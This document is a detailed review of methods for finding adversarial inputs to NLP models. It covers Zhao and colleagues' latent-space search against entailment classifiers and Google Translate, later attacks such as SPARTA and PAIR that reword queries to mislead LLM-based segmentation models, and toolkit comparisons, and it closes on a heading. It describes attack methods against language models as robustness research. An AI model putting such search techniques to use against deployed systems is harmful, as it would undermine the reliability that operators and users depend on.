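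For text, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) uses "label preservation" to mean that a human reader would still give the text its original correct label. Its generator tended to produce reviews that the classifier placed in the opposite class with high confidence, which suggests that the sentiment itself may have changed. To discourage this, the researchers trained the generator toward less confident predictions. When it changed a negative review to make the classifier call it positive, the target was 60% positive instead of 100%. In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one language model on the texts of each class and used the models' probabilities, rather than textual similarity, to reject changes that might alter the label for a human reader.

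A filter like that of Lei and colleagues checks the right property, since a similarity score would treat the crying man and the man in the bed alike. For entailment, the filter would also have to consider the premise, because the label belongs to a pair of sentences. It would still make mistakes, so somebody would have to check a sample by hand.

### Google Translate in October 2017

Zhao and colleagues tested the English-to-German version of Google Translate as it stood on October 15, 2017. A translation has no predicted class label to flip, so they used a probing function instead, a test that a translation either passes or fails. The search starts from an English sentence whose translation fails the test and looks for a nearby sentence whose translation passes. An "adversary" found this way exposes a fault only if the test detects a fault rather than something harmless.

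Their first test was whether the German contained the word "stehen", meaning "stand". All three published cases start from people who are sitting:

- "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" became "A man and woman stand on the bench".
- "Asian women are sitting in a Restraunt" became "Asian kids are standing in a Restraunt".
- "People sitting on the floor" became "People standing on the field".

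The translations contain "stehen" because the new English sentences contain "stand" or "standing". The translations are correct, even for the sentence that misspells "restaurant". Zhao and colleagues say these cases don't reveal weaknesses, and suggest using them to learn languages instead.

A stricter test could have looked for errors. Michel and colleagues suggest scoring attacks that introduce a keyword by checking both that the keyword appears in the translation and that its counterpart is absent from the source. All three cases would fail that check. A person would still have to read the results, because "stehen" can be correct when the English has no "stand". For example, German speakers often say that trees "stehen" in a garden where English speakers would say that there are trees in it.

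The second test does target a fault. It passes if the English sentence contains two particular verbs and the German translates only one of them. The paper prints four such cases.

| English sentence found by the search | Google's German | What the German says |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. | People who are sitting in a living-room meal |
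| A man walking down a street playing. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. | A man who is playing along a street |
| A man is laughing walking down the ground. | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden. | A man is laughing on the floor |
| She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit. | She is cooking for a wedding |

The last case is the most convincing. The English is acceptable and the German is fluent, but the missing word changes the meaning. A reader of the German would believe that the woman is preparing food for a wedding and would have no reason to suspect an error.

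The street case is also a real omission, because the German conveys "walking" only through the sense of movement in "entlang" ("along"). The English is a little strange because it doesn't say what the man is playing, but "Laughing walking down the ground" is stranger. A translator would have to guess what that sentence meant, and leaving out a word might be reasonable.

In the living-room case, the system made a translation error by joining "Wohnzimmer" (living room) and "essen" (to eat) into a single compound noun, "Wohnzimmeressen". Because "Essen" as a noun means a meal, the German sentence describes people sitting in a living-room meal. A search for "essen" finds it only if the search also matches parts of words. Zhao and colleagues give the English as "People sitting in a living room", which leaves out the meal and makes the error look like a dropped verb.

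The translation was already faulty before the search began, though in a different way. Google translated the original sentence, "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", as "Leute, die in einem dim Restaurant essen sitzen". This keeps both verbs, but it leaves "dim" in English and strings "essen sitzen" together awkwardly.

From these cases, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a word acting as a gerund in English "often gets dropped" by the system. The evidence doesn't support "often", because they searched specifically for sentences whose translations lacked a verb and don't report how many of the two-verb sentences they submitted kept both verbs. "Gerund" doesn't fit every case, since "dressed" is a past participle.

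The examples suggest a narrower explanation, that Google may drop one of two verbs when no word such as "and" or "while" connects them. All four English sentences place one verb form after another without a connecting word. Two of the originals have one, in "while laughing and walking" and "while wearing a dress", and Google translated both parts. The restaurant sentence counts against this explanation, because it has no connecting word and keeps both verbs. Comparing "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" with "She is cooking while dressed for a wedding" would have tested the idea with one extra translation. The search is useful for finding cases that raise such questions.

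Michel and colleagues propose that an adversary for translation should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Otherwise, they note, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial". They list the natural-adversary paper among work that did not explicitly evaluate whether the source kept its meaning. The dropped-verb cases do poorly by this standard. A woman cooking in a dress and a woman cooking in her wedding clothes differ in detail, but elderly people walking down a city street have little in common with one man who is playing.

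I think this objection matters less here than for the entailment examples, because a bilingual reader can compare "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" directly with its German translation and see that the translation is wrong, however the English sentence was produced. Preserving the original sentence's meaning is still essential when a program scores the new translation against a reference translation of the original, as in Michel and colleagues' experiments, and for the claim that a tiny change broke the system.

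### From cases to a rate

The comparison of entailment classifiers involved 3,780 searches, so the six published hypotheses are a tiny fraction of what such an experiment returns. By the judgements above, five of the six keep their correct label. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 36% to over 99%. But they aren't a random sample, and they are based on only two premises, so the uncertainty is even greater than that range suggests.

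The useful figure is the share of searches that end in a readable sentence whose new prediction is wrong. Estimating it requires correct labels for a random sample of adversaries, but the paper's small human study covered grammar and similarity instead. The attack's ordinary success rate, the share of inputs for which it finds a changed prediction, would not help much, because an outward search would nearly always succeed, even against a perfect classifier.

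Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of such a figure. They took 100 correctly predicted inputs for each of two tasks, generated an adversary for each where they could, and asked at least ten people to rate, from 1 to 5, how close each adversary was in meaning to its original. An adversary counted only if its median rating was 4 or more. The automatic method succeeded in 36% of 300 comparisons for questions about images and 26% for film reviews. These percentages include the failures, which a table of chosen examples leaves out.

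They also measured how often a particular change causes a mistake. Replacing "color" with "colour" made an image-question system get 2.2% of its previously correct answers wrong, and replacing "movie" with "film" made a review classifier get 2% of its previously correct predictions wrong. A comparable test of the LSTM would replace "man" with "person" in every hypothesis where this leaves the correct label unchanged, and count how many correct predictions change to "entailment".

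## Comparing classifiers by latent distance, and the human ratings

If changing one classifier's answer takes a longer step in the noise space than changing another's, the first classifier may be the better one. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues tested this on three entailment classifiers. They ran a search against each one from the same 1,260 SNLI test sentences, and reported these results in 2018:

| Target classifier | Accuracy | Mean Δz | Share of largest distances |
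|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector average | 62.04% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The last column shows how often each classifier's adversary was the farthest of the three from the original sentence. Both measures rank the classifiers in the same order as their accuracy.

### The sign test

The paper reports that the differences are significant at p < 0.0005 by the sign test. For each sentence, this test records only which of two classifiers needed the longer step, not how much longer it was, so a few sentences with very large distances can't decide the result. If the two classifiers were equally hard to fool, each would need the longer step about half the time, and p is the chance that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In the 2017 version, LeNet's adversary was farther than the random forest's for 68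 of 100 digit images. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 0.04% of the time.

The TreeLSTM clearly leads, since its adversary was the farthest for about 830 of the 1,260 sentences. The other two classifiers are close, with the farthest adversary for about 227 and 189 sentences. If these two were equally likely to come first, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. A full sign test would also compare them on the sentences where the TreeLSTM came first, but the published shares don't include that comparison.

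The gaps between classifiers also changed across versions of the paper. In 2017, the share of cases in which each classifier had the farthest adversary was 0.11 for the word-vector average, 0.35 for the LSTM and 0.54 for the TreeLSTM, so the LSTM had it about three times as often as the word-vector average. The TreeLSTM's mean distance was 0.17 in 2017 and 0.26 a year later, while the other two means stayed the same. All three accuracies are identical in both versions, so the classifiers presumably didn't change, but the search procedure did, and perhaps the autoencoder as well.

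That matters when converting distances into accuracies. On a scale drawn from the 2018 results, a distance of 0.17 lies a quarter of the way from the LSTM's to the TreeLSTM's, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. The TreeLSTM's actual accuracy was 89%.

Three classifiers are too few to show whether distance follows accuracy, and adding more test sentences would not change that. Three classifiers would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. These three also differ in design, and any of those differences could affect how far a search has to go.

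### The 80 digit classifiers

The digit experiments cover many more classifiers. A random forest of five trees was 90.45% accurate and had a mean distance of 1.24, while LeNet was 98.71% accurate and had a mean distance of 1.61. Zhao and colleagues then trained a series of networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons. In another series, they lowered dropout, the share of neurons switched off at random during training, from 0.9 to 0. Mean distance followed much the same trend as accuracy in both series. They also found a strong correlation between accuracy and mean distance across 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, regularization and amount of training data.

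This is their best evidence, but it comes from networks trained on a single task, and some of those networks were deliberately handicapped. A network with two hidden neurons is unlikely to tell ten digits apart. Latent distance could distinguish such a network from a good one and still fail to distinguish a classifier that is 97% accurate from one that is 98% accurate.

### The claim in its strongest form

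Zhao and colleagues conclude from these results that their method can help evaluate the accuracy of black-box classifiers without labelled data. This would help someone who has plenty of text but no labels choose between two commercial services. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), says that the experiments "prove" their conclusion.

Less accurate classifiers should have shorter latent distances. A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the correct label changes, so its latent distance is the distance to the nearest sentence with a different correct label. An inaccurate classifier also changes its answer in places where it shouldn't, so the search can find a change closer to the original sentence.

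Experiments on images support this. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked it through the latent space of a generative model. The attack succeeded less often as the network's error on ordinary test images fell. They conclude that robustness to plausible inputs "is essentially generalization", since an adversarial example that could really occur is another test error.

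But their experiment relied on labels, because they counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly and trained a separate generative model for each class so that a changed image would keep its correct label. Zhao and colleagues' search does neither. The link was also weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generative model was less faithful. The ARAE's problems with fluency and with keeping similar sentences close together suggest that the link would be weaker for text too.

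### Classifiers that break the link

The argument covers only one kind of error. A classifier can also keep its answer when it should change it, for instance by ignoring the difference between "outdoors" and "indoors". The search then continues past the nearest point where the correct label changes and ends farther out, which makes the classifier look better.

An extreme case is a classifier that answers "contradiction" to everything. SNLI's workers wrote one caption for each label, so this classifier is right about a third of the time, far less often than any of the three in the experiment. But because its answer never changes, its latent distance is infinite, and it ranks above all three by this measure.

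Counting how often this classifier gives each answer would expose it without any labels. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) develops a similar idea for images. Across many altered versions of a test set, how evenly a classifier spread its predictions over the classes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with its accuracy.

Other counterexamples also pass that check. Suppose we relabel the TreeLSTM's outputs so that "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction", and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". Its predictions still change at the same points, so every distance is the same, and its answers are spread just as evenly across the labels. But every answer that was correct is now wrong, so accuracy is at most 10.96%.

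A classifier could even do well on distance with answers that have nothing to do with entailment. It could run the inverter on each sentence and choose between two answers based on whether the first of the 100 numbers is positive. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that flat boundaries of this kind in the noise space keep flips as far away as possible. Apart from round-trip errors, the true mean distance would be about 0.80, three times the TreeLSTM's.

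Nobody would use such classifiers in practice, but they show that the correlation depends on all 80 of the digit networks having been trained in the usual way to predict the same labels correctly. Among networks trained like this, distance may still be a useful rough guide.

Other methods face the same difficulty. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works in all scenarios. Later work often has a narrower goal. *MANO* (2024), for example, aims for a score that increases linearly with a given classifier's accuracy on unlabelled test data. Following one classifier across several test sets avoids comparing models with different designs.

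### Accuracy and robustness

Zhao and colleagues treat a larger Δz as a sign of robustness and cite the classifiers' accuracy in support. But a more accurate classifier is not always more robust. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured how much an attack had to alter an image's pixels to fool each of 18 well-known image classifiers, using only images that the classifier had got right. The more accurate classifiers tended to be easier to fool, the opposite of the trend in latent distance. There were exceptions, including one small network that was only 59.1% accurate and still among the easiest to fool. A network's architecture mattered more than its size.

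Stutz and colleagues found neither trend for pixel changes. When they gave the same network more training data, its accuracy improved but its resistance to ordinary adversarial examples barely changed. They point out that Su and colleagues compared different architectures, which could explain the disagreement. The same caution applies to the three entailment classifiers, which also differ in architecture.

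None of this refutes the digit correlation, because pixel attacks nearly always produce images unlike real data, while a latent search is designed to stay among plausible ones. More accurate classifiers can therefore have longer, shorter or unchanged distances, depending on which distance is measured. There is reason to expect latent distance to track accuracy only to the extent that the generator's output resembles real sentences.

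### How far is 0.26?

A typical noise vector has a length close to 10, so the mean distances for text are 1.2% to 2.6% of that length. A step of 0.26 changes each of the 100 numbers in the vector by roughly 0.02, while those numbers typically vary by about 1. For digits, the steps are 16% to 20% of the typical length.

The length of 10 is a misleading yardstick, though. Only movement toward a boundary helps to cross it, and a normal vector varies by about 1 in any single direction, however many other directions there are. Fawzi and colleagues turn this into a limit that holds for every classifier. If no answer takes up more than half of the noise space, then

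$$P(\Delta z \le \eta) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2}$$

Here P is the share of random noise vectors whose nearest flip lies within a distance η. At least 83% of the vectors have a flip within a distance of 2, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on how smooth the generator is.

A sharper form of the bound takes account of how common each answer is. For three equally common answers, it implies that the mean distance to the nearest flip can't exceed

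$$3\varphi(a) - a \approx 0.66$$

where φ is the normal density and a ≈ 0.43 is the value below which two thirds of a normal distribution lies. Equal shares are unlikely here, because the premise stays fixed and most random captions contradict it. If "contradiction" took up 80% of the noise space and the other two answers 10% each, the ceiling would be about 1.05.

The TreeLSTM's mean of 0.26 is 25% to 39% of these upper limits, and the word-vector average's 0.12 is 11% to 18%, so the steps look less negligible. The comparison is rough because the limits assume random noise vectors and the exact nearest point where the prediction flips, while the experiment started from real sentences and used a random search that tends to overshoot that point.

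Even so, it is odd that such short steps can turn a man walking his dog into a man winning a race. The regions belonging to different sentences may be so small or tightly packed that a short step crosses several of them. Or the inverter and generator may fail to reproduce the original sentence accurately. We can't tell which from the means, because a mean of 0.12 could come from sentences that all flip near 0.12, or from half that flip immediately and half that flip at 0.24.

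Faulty reconstructions would affect all three classifiers, so they don't obviously explain the ranking. They may even weaken it, because an accurate classifier is more likely to get a near-zero distance when encoding and decoding a sentence changes its correct label. Recording where the wording first changes, as well as where the classifier's answer changes, would show how much of each distance is due to the autoencoder.

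For the same reason, distances from two different autoencoders can't be compared directly. Retraining the ARAE produces a new noise space, in which the same two sentences may be twice as far apart.

The search settings also affect the measured distances. OpenAttack's version begins with ten random vectors whose elements lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and it doubles that range up to five times if no prediction changes. With 100 elements, nearly all the vectors in the first round have a length close to 0.29. The shortest distance this version would normally find is therefore longer than all three published means, and the version could easily give the word-vector average and the LSTM the same distance.

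### The pilot ratings

Zhao and colleagues also ran what they call a pilot study, in which people judged the adversaries. They chose 20 SNLI pairs at random, generated one adversary per pair against the LSTM and another against the TreeLSTM, and collected four responses to each question. Each figure is therefore based on about 80 answers.

| Target classifier | Grammatical? | Similar to the original? |
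|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM | 0.78 | 0.58 |

These figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so the raters probably saw adversaries from the older, iterative search.

The adversaries for the TreeLSTM, the better classifier, got lower ratings on both counts. The method should produce this result, because a search against the TreeLSTM usually goes farther, and longer steps tend to change more of a sentence and make it less fluent. Also, the more accurate a classifier is, the more often its answer changes only because the correct label has changed, and such a sentence can't mean the same as the original.

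The sample is too small to say much about grammar. If all 80 answers per classifier were independent, the difference of 8 or 9 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 21 points. The gap in similarity is clearer, at about 24 points with an interval from 10 to 38. But four people rated each sentence, so their answers aren't independent. If the four always agreed, the effective sample would be only 20 answers per classifier, and the interval for similarity would widen to between −4 and 51 points.

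The paper could have compared Δz with the ratings sentence by sentence, to check whether people found the adversaries with a smaller Δz more similar. It had 40 rated adversaries to use for this. The two group averages are consistent with that relationship but are a weak test of it.

Neither question in the table concerns the correct label, and the 2018 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper reports no others for this task. The 2017 version also asked raters what label they would give each adversary. Their rate of agreement with the classifier was 0.37 for the LSTM and 0.58 for the TreeLSTM. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which presents a word-substitution attack on sentiment and entailment classifiers, had people both classify the altered texts and judge their similarity to the originals.

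The TreeLSTM's 0.58 most naturally means that 58% of the responses matched its new prediction. If so, the raters thought more often than not that the TreeLSTM had classified its "adversary" correctly. The other 42% roughly estimates how often the search exposed a mistake, compared with 63% for the LSTM. Both estimates are uncertain because the sample was small and even SNLI's own annotators often disagreed about labels. The LSTM's 0.37 is hard to distinguish from the one-third match rate expected from random guessing among three labels.

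The digit ratings show the same pattern with more data. Zhao and colleagues generated adversaries from 20 images against the random forest and LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. People said that 88% of the random forest's adversaries and 71% of LeNet's looked handwritten. They chose the random forest's adversary as the closer of the two to the original 87% of the time. In the 2017 version, they agreed with the random forest's new label in 17% of responses and with LeNet's in 59%.

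With ten digits to choose from, 59% is far above chance. Most of the images counted as fooling LeNet looked to the raters like the digit LeNet predicted. LeNet's distances therefore seem to be largely distances to real examples of other digits, which supports the argument that distance is linked to accuracy. The result also means that the search exposes fewer mistakes per adversary in LeNet, the better classifier.

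## Later experiments with other sentence spaces and other searches

The 2018 method combines a sentence space, a random search and a rule that counts any change in the model's prediction as a success. Later researchers changed all three, usually more than one at a time, so it is rarely clear which change improved the results.

### A learned manifold and a white-box attack

Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) argue in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* that forcing latent vectors into a normal distribution loses information about what the inputs mean, and that the search, which tests points around each input one after another, is too inefficient.

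The objection to the latent space applies only partly to the ARAE. The evidence cited for it concerns variational autoencoders, where training pushes the sentence codes toward a normal distribution. In the ARAE, only the noise vectors have to be normally distributed.

Dia and colleagues instead learn where the codes of real data lie, which they call the manifold, without choosing a distribution in advance. They train five versions of the encoder together. If θ stands for the weights of one version, each update has the form

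$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \operatorname*{avg}_{j}\bigl[k(\theta_j,\theta)\,\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(\theta_j) + \nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j,\theta)\bigr]$$

Here α is the step size and k is larger for versions with similar weights. The left-hand term moves θ toward weights that explain the data well, with similar versions counting most. The right-hand term pushes the versions apart so they don't all end up the same. The technique is called Stein variational gradient descent.

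A second set of encoders learns to produce slightly shifted codes. For each batch, the program finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the codes, and the new encoders learn to turn a code z into roughly

$$z' = z + \delta \odot \operatorname{sign}(u)$$

where u is one of those unit vectors, sign(u) replaces each of its numbers with +1 or −1, and δ holds small shifts that the program also learns. The aim is to keep z′ among the codes of real sentences. Taking signs can tilt a step away from the directions the batch spans, so a further update pulls the second set of encoders back toward the first.

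The decoder then generates the new sentence. Training first brings this sentence within a fixed distance of the original, then adds the target classifier's loss, with a gradient that pushes towards a wrong answer. The 2018 search restricts only the noise vector, while this attack also restricts the decoder's output.

Using that gradient requires full access to the classifier, so the attack cannot be used to test a commercial service. The attack must also be trained first, which takes 1,000 passes in the published settings and must be repeated for each new target, but it can then attack a new sentence without a search. Dia and colleagues call the method efficient but give no timings or query counts to compare with the 2018 search.

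A later text experiment attacked an SNLI classifier with 89.42% accuracy, using hypotheses of up to ten words. It still used the ARAE to represent words. The ARAE's decoder was also tried, but a convolutional decoder produced clearer sentences.

Their definition of a text adversary is stricter than the 2018 one. The classifier must label the original correctly, a person must confirm that the correct label has stayed the same, and the classifier must give the new sentence a different label. Some of the published examples are very good. For a premise about people gathered together, "There is a group here" became "There is a group there", and the prediction changed from entailment to contradiction. For a premise about three dogs, "There are four dogs" became "There are five dogs", and the prediction changed from contradiction to neutral. But eleven of the twelve printed examples start from a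 contradiction, and most changes to a hypothesis leave that label correct.

They also print nine outputs that the program wrongly counted as adversarial. With the premise "A skier", for example, "Someone is skiing" became "Man is skiing", for which "neutral" is the correct label. In a more puzzling entry, the premise has three youngsters shovelling snow, and "Children working to clear snow" became "Kids working to clear snow", labelled "neutral". That label is hard to defend as a person's judgement, but if it is the classifier's prediction, they have listed an almost perfect adversary as a failure.

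Dia and colleagues found that a more accurate decoder makes it harder to produce a sentence that differs from the original but keeps its meaning. Small shifts in the latent code often leave the sentence unchanged, and large ones can turn it into nonsense.

### Side by side with the 2018 method

In the same work, people judged 20 of the new adversaries and 20 that the 2018 method had produced against its TreeLSTM. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Examples*, Kariyappa and Dia repeated the comparison for a revised version of the attack, with 100 adversaries from each method and a random sample.

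| Question | Pairs per method | Selection | New attack | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantically sound? | 20 | by hand | 83.7% | 79.6% |
| Similar to the original? | 20 | by hand | 60.4% | 56.3% |
| Semantically sound? | 100 | by hand | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| Similar to the original? | 100 | by hand | 61.2% | 55.9% |
| Both adversarial and sound? | 100 | at random | 60.3% | 53.7% |

The new attack leads by a small margin in every row. On 20 pairs, a gap of four percentage points is less than one pair. In the random sample the gap is 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 20 if the pairs are independent. The attacks also had different targets, and only the new, white-box attack could use its target's gradient. With that access and a newly designed space, it might have been expected to lead by more.

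The later figures in the column for the 2018 method are very close to those from Zhengli Zhao and colleagues' raters, who called 78% of the TreeLSTM's adversaries grammatical and 58% similar to their originals. However, the later question was about soundness, which isn't quite the same as grammar.

The 2018 paper does not report the share of searches that end in a readable sentence and a real mistake. The closest figure is the 53.7% in the last row, with an interval from about 44% to 63%. The label ratings in the 2017 version suggested 42% from a smaller sample, so roughly half seems a fair estimate for an accurate entailment classifier. Kariyappa and Dia acknowledge that a "sizeable number" of outputs from both methods are not adversarial.

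### SONAR and a space trained on meaning

In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) return to black-box search, but with a much larger autoencoder and a different kind of target, reasoning segmentation models. These models take a picture and a query, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and mark the pixels of the object that answers it. The attack rewords the query so that the model marks the wrong pixels.

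Their sentence space comes from SONAR, a pretrained multilingual autoencoder built on a translation model with about a billion parameters. Its encoder turns a sentence into 768 numbers. SONAR learned to translate sentences, to give translations of the same sentence similar codes, to reproduce sentences and to restore corrupted ones. This training encourages sentences that say the same thing in different words to have similar codes, which the ARAE's objective does not do. Training to restore corrupted inputs also put similar strings near one another in Shen and colleagues' artificial data.

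The search runs directly on SONAR's codes, so it needs no generator or inverter and avoids the errors of mapping a code to noise and back. But without noise vectors drawn from a known distribution, there is no typical length for judging whether a code has left the region of ordinary sentences.

Zinkovich and colleagues tested how well SONAR reproduces queries from ReasonSeg, a standard collection for this task, without training it on them. Its BLEU score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 and 0.02 for two other models. Cífka and colleagues' better ARAE scored about the same on news sentences, but it had been trained on that kind of text. At a score of 0.72, encoding and decoding alone still change some queries, and the results don't separate failures caused by this step from those caused by the search.

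They also checked whether paraphrases had nearby codes, using 790 queries with up to five paraphrases each. SONAR grouped them about as well as CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with pictures, though less well as sentences grew longer. One of the 768 numbers had a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length. Part of the distance between two codes therefore reflects length, and a short paraphrase of a long query may be farther from it than the difference in meaning warrants.

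### A search that learns from its failures

SPARTA draws candidate codes from a normal distribution around a centre μ, which starts at the code of the original query:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2)\bigr), \qquad \mu_{\text{start}} = E(x)$$

In each round it draws 32 codes, decodes them and submits the resulting queries with the picture. It scores each answer by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's mask and the correct one, divided by the area that either covers. The reward is −IoU, so worse masks earn more. A small network predicts the reward. Codes that beat the prediction pull the centre toward themselves, and codes that fall short push it away. The update minimises

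$$-2\,\operatorname*{avg}_i[l_i] \;+\; \operatorname*{avg}_i\bigl[(R_i - V)^2\bigr] \;+\; 50{,}000\,\lVert \mu - E(x)\rVert^2$$

where R_i is the reward for sample i and V the predicted reward. The term l_i multiplies the sample's advantage over the prediction by how much more likely the update makes that sample, and it removes the incentive to change this likelihood by more than 20%. This limit is the main feature of proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method. The last term penalises moving the centre away from the original, but individual samples may still land farther out.

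The 2018 search gets no guidance from a round without a flip, whereas SPARTA can use a small drop in IoU, such as from 0.80 to 0.75, to direct its search. The same procedure would work on a text classifier that returns its probabilities. If the classifier returned only a label, every sample would get the same reward until one caused a flip, so the search would have little to guide it. SPARTA also needs the correct mask for each picture, while the 2018 method runs on unlabelled sentences.

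Zinkovich and colleagues don't state a budget for calls to the segmentation model. Their settings list 100 rounds of 32 samples, or 3,200 calls for each original query, which is slightly more than the estimated 1,200 to 2,600 for the 2018 searches on text. But they also say they gave a rival attack ten rounds to match SPARTA, which would imply only 320 calls. The whole evaluation took 1,728 GPU-hours, or about half an hour per query and model with all the attacks included.

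### How often SPARTA succeeded

The researchers attacked six versions of three segmentation models, using 300 queries from ReasonSeg and 300 from the larger LLMSeg-40k. An attack succeeded at the 10% level if an automatic check accepted the new query as a paraphrase and IoU fell by at least a tenth. The table compares SPARTA with whichever of three other attacks did best.

| Target model | LLMSeg-40k: best rival | LLMSeg-40k: SPARTA | ReasonSeg: best rival | ReasonSeg: SPARTA |
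|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 25.1% | 42.4% | 24.9% | 40.8% |
| LISA-explanatory 7B | 25.5% | 42.5% | 24.1% | 26.9% |
| LISA 13B | 21.0% | 38.4% | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| LISA-explanatory 13B | 21.8% | 40.8% | 19.9% | 32.8% |
| LISA++ 7B | 19.7% | 23.9% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| GSVA 13B | 29.5% | 44.5% | 25.4% | 37.0% |

SPARTA did clearly worse than a competing method on LISA++ with ReasonSeg. On LISA-explanatory 7B, its success rate was higher at the 10% threshold but slightly lower on average across all thresholds (14.0% versus 14.6%).

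A drop in IoU of a tenth, say from 0.80 to 0.72, is a mild failure, because the model has probably still found the right object but drawn its outline less well. A text classifier that changes "entailment" to "contradiction" can't be partly right, so these percentages aren't comparable with success rates against classifiers.

The rival methods also had far fewer attempts. In PAIR, a large language model rewrites the query ten times and receives the IoU after each try. Another method asks the same language model, Qwen3-32B, for one paraphrase. That single paraphrase succeeded 25.1% of the time against LISA 7B on LLMSeg-40k, more often than PAIR and more than half as often as SPARTA. A fairer comparison would have taken a hundred paraphrases from Qwen and kept the most damaging valid one. The third method, GBDA, follows the segmentation model's gradient but can only replace words, and its success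 rate never exceeded 15%.

Taking the best result from all four attacks raised the success rate against LISA 7B on LLMSeg-40k from 42.4% to 58.1%. The simpler attacks therefore found many failures that SPARTA missed, despite its larger budget.

### Checking paraphrases automatically

Zinkovich and colleagues accept a rewording only if it passes a check for meaning, which the 2018 search did not require. Qwen3-32B rates each pair of original and reworded queries from 1 to 5 after seeing ten worked examples, and only a 5 passes. A simple rule rejects any change to capitalisation or final punctuation. Another model turns both queries into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them must exceed 0.825. This last filter is meant to catch riddles, which language models tend to accept. PAIR, for instance, replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something that is neither the main ingredient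 nor the garnish, and the language model rated it as valid.

The researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand to test this. The best setup had a precision of 0.671 (people agreed with about two thirds of the pairs it accepted) and a recall of 0.847 (it accepted about 85% of the valid pairs). The F-score, which combines the two, was 0.749. With the simplest instructions and no filters, precision was 0.480.

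They chose the similarity threshold on the same 310 pairs, so the score is probably a little too high. But the sample was deliberately difficult. It included 60 pairs in which the new query was more than twice as long as the original, and these pairs caused many of the errors. Precision among the successes in the table could therefore be higher or lower than 0.671.

If a third of the accepted queries were invalid, about 28 percentage points of SPARTA's 42.4% success rate against LISA 7B would be confirmed. Some of the remaining successes might also count, because another candidate from the same search could be valid. The size of SPARTA's lead depends on whether the check makes more mistakes with its sentences than with its rivals'. If the check's precision on SPARTA's successes were less than about 59% of its precision on Qwen's, SPARTA's confirmed lead on LISA 7B would disappear. The published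 figures don't break precision down by attack.

The check may make more mistakes with SPARTA, because the procedure keeps whichever accepted query lowers IoU most, and a query whose meaning has changed can lower it a great deal. An attack with more candidates has more chances to get such a query past the check. Another language model, used with the same filters, reached a precision of 0.798 but recognised only 60% of the valid pairs. Using it would have produced lower but more trustworthy success rates.

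Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't guarantee valid paraphrases, and that some accepted ones may seem unnatural to users. They attribute this to the limits of current text autoencoders. Even a model far larger than the ARAE does not always produce fluent text from latent points that don't correspond to real sentences.

### A toolkit comparison that leaves out the search

A simpler alternative to searching a latent space is to edit the words directly. In *OpenAttack*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) compared 15 attacks on BERT, a pretrained language model. They had trained it to classify film reviews, which it did with 90.31% accuracy. They started from 1,000 correctly classified sentences and allowed at most 500 queries per sentence. One of the attacks, "GAN", is their version of the 2018 method.

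| Attack | Success | Similarity to original | Perplexity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 41% | 0.26 | 512 | 2.0 |
| SCPN (rewrites the sentence) | 68% | 0.56 | 432 | 11.0 |
| TextFooler (swaps words) | 90% | 0.87 | 621 | 130.5 |
| BERT-ATTACK (swaps words) | 87% | 0.86 | 796 | 51.9 |
| Genetic (swaps words) | 36% | 0.88 | 689 | 242.1 |

Two queries are far too few for the 2018 search, but they fit OpenAttack's default setting, which decodes one noisy reconstruction of the review and stops. Unrelated outputs alone could explain the 41%. If the autoencoder returned an unrelated sentence every time, a two-class classifier would change its prediction about half the time, and a similarity of 0.26 suggests that many outputs were close to unrelated.

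Zeng and colleagues say they confirmed their implementations by comparing them with the originally reported results. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues never attacked a film-review classifier, so Zeng's group had no original result to compare with in this setting.

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) uses the same code and applies six attacks to 20 classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. TextFooler and PWWS, another word-swapping attack, succeeded most often, and GAN was among the least successful. All the sentences came from film and product reviews, so the researchers probably used the default setting too. Several of the classifiers were also trained for quite different tasks, such as judging the sentiment of Japanese text. Neither study tests the 2018 search, so the low scores for "GAN" shouldn't count as evidence against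 it.

The toolkit's entailment setting does search, using the inverter and generator, but it submits at most 60 candidates per sentence, far fewer than in 2018.

### What word edits achieve and what they cost

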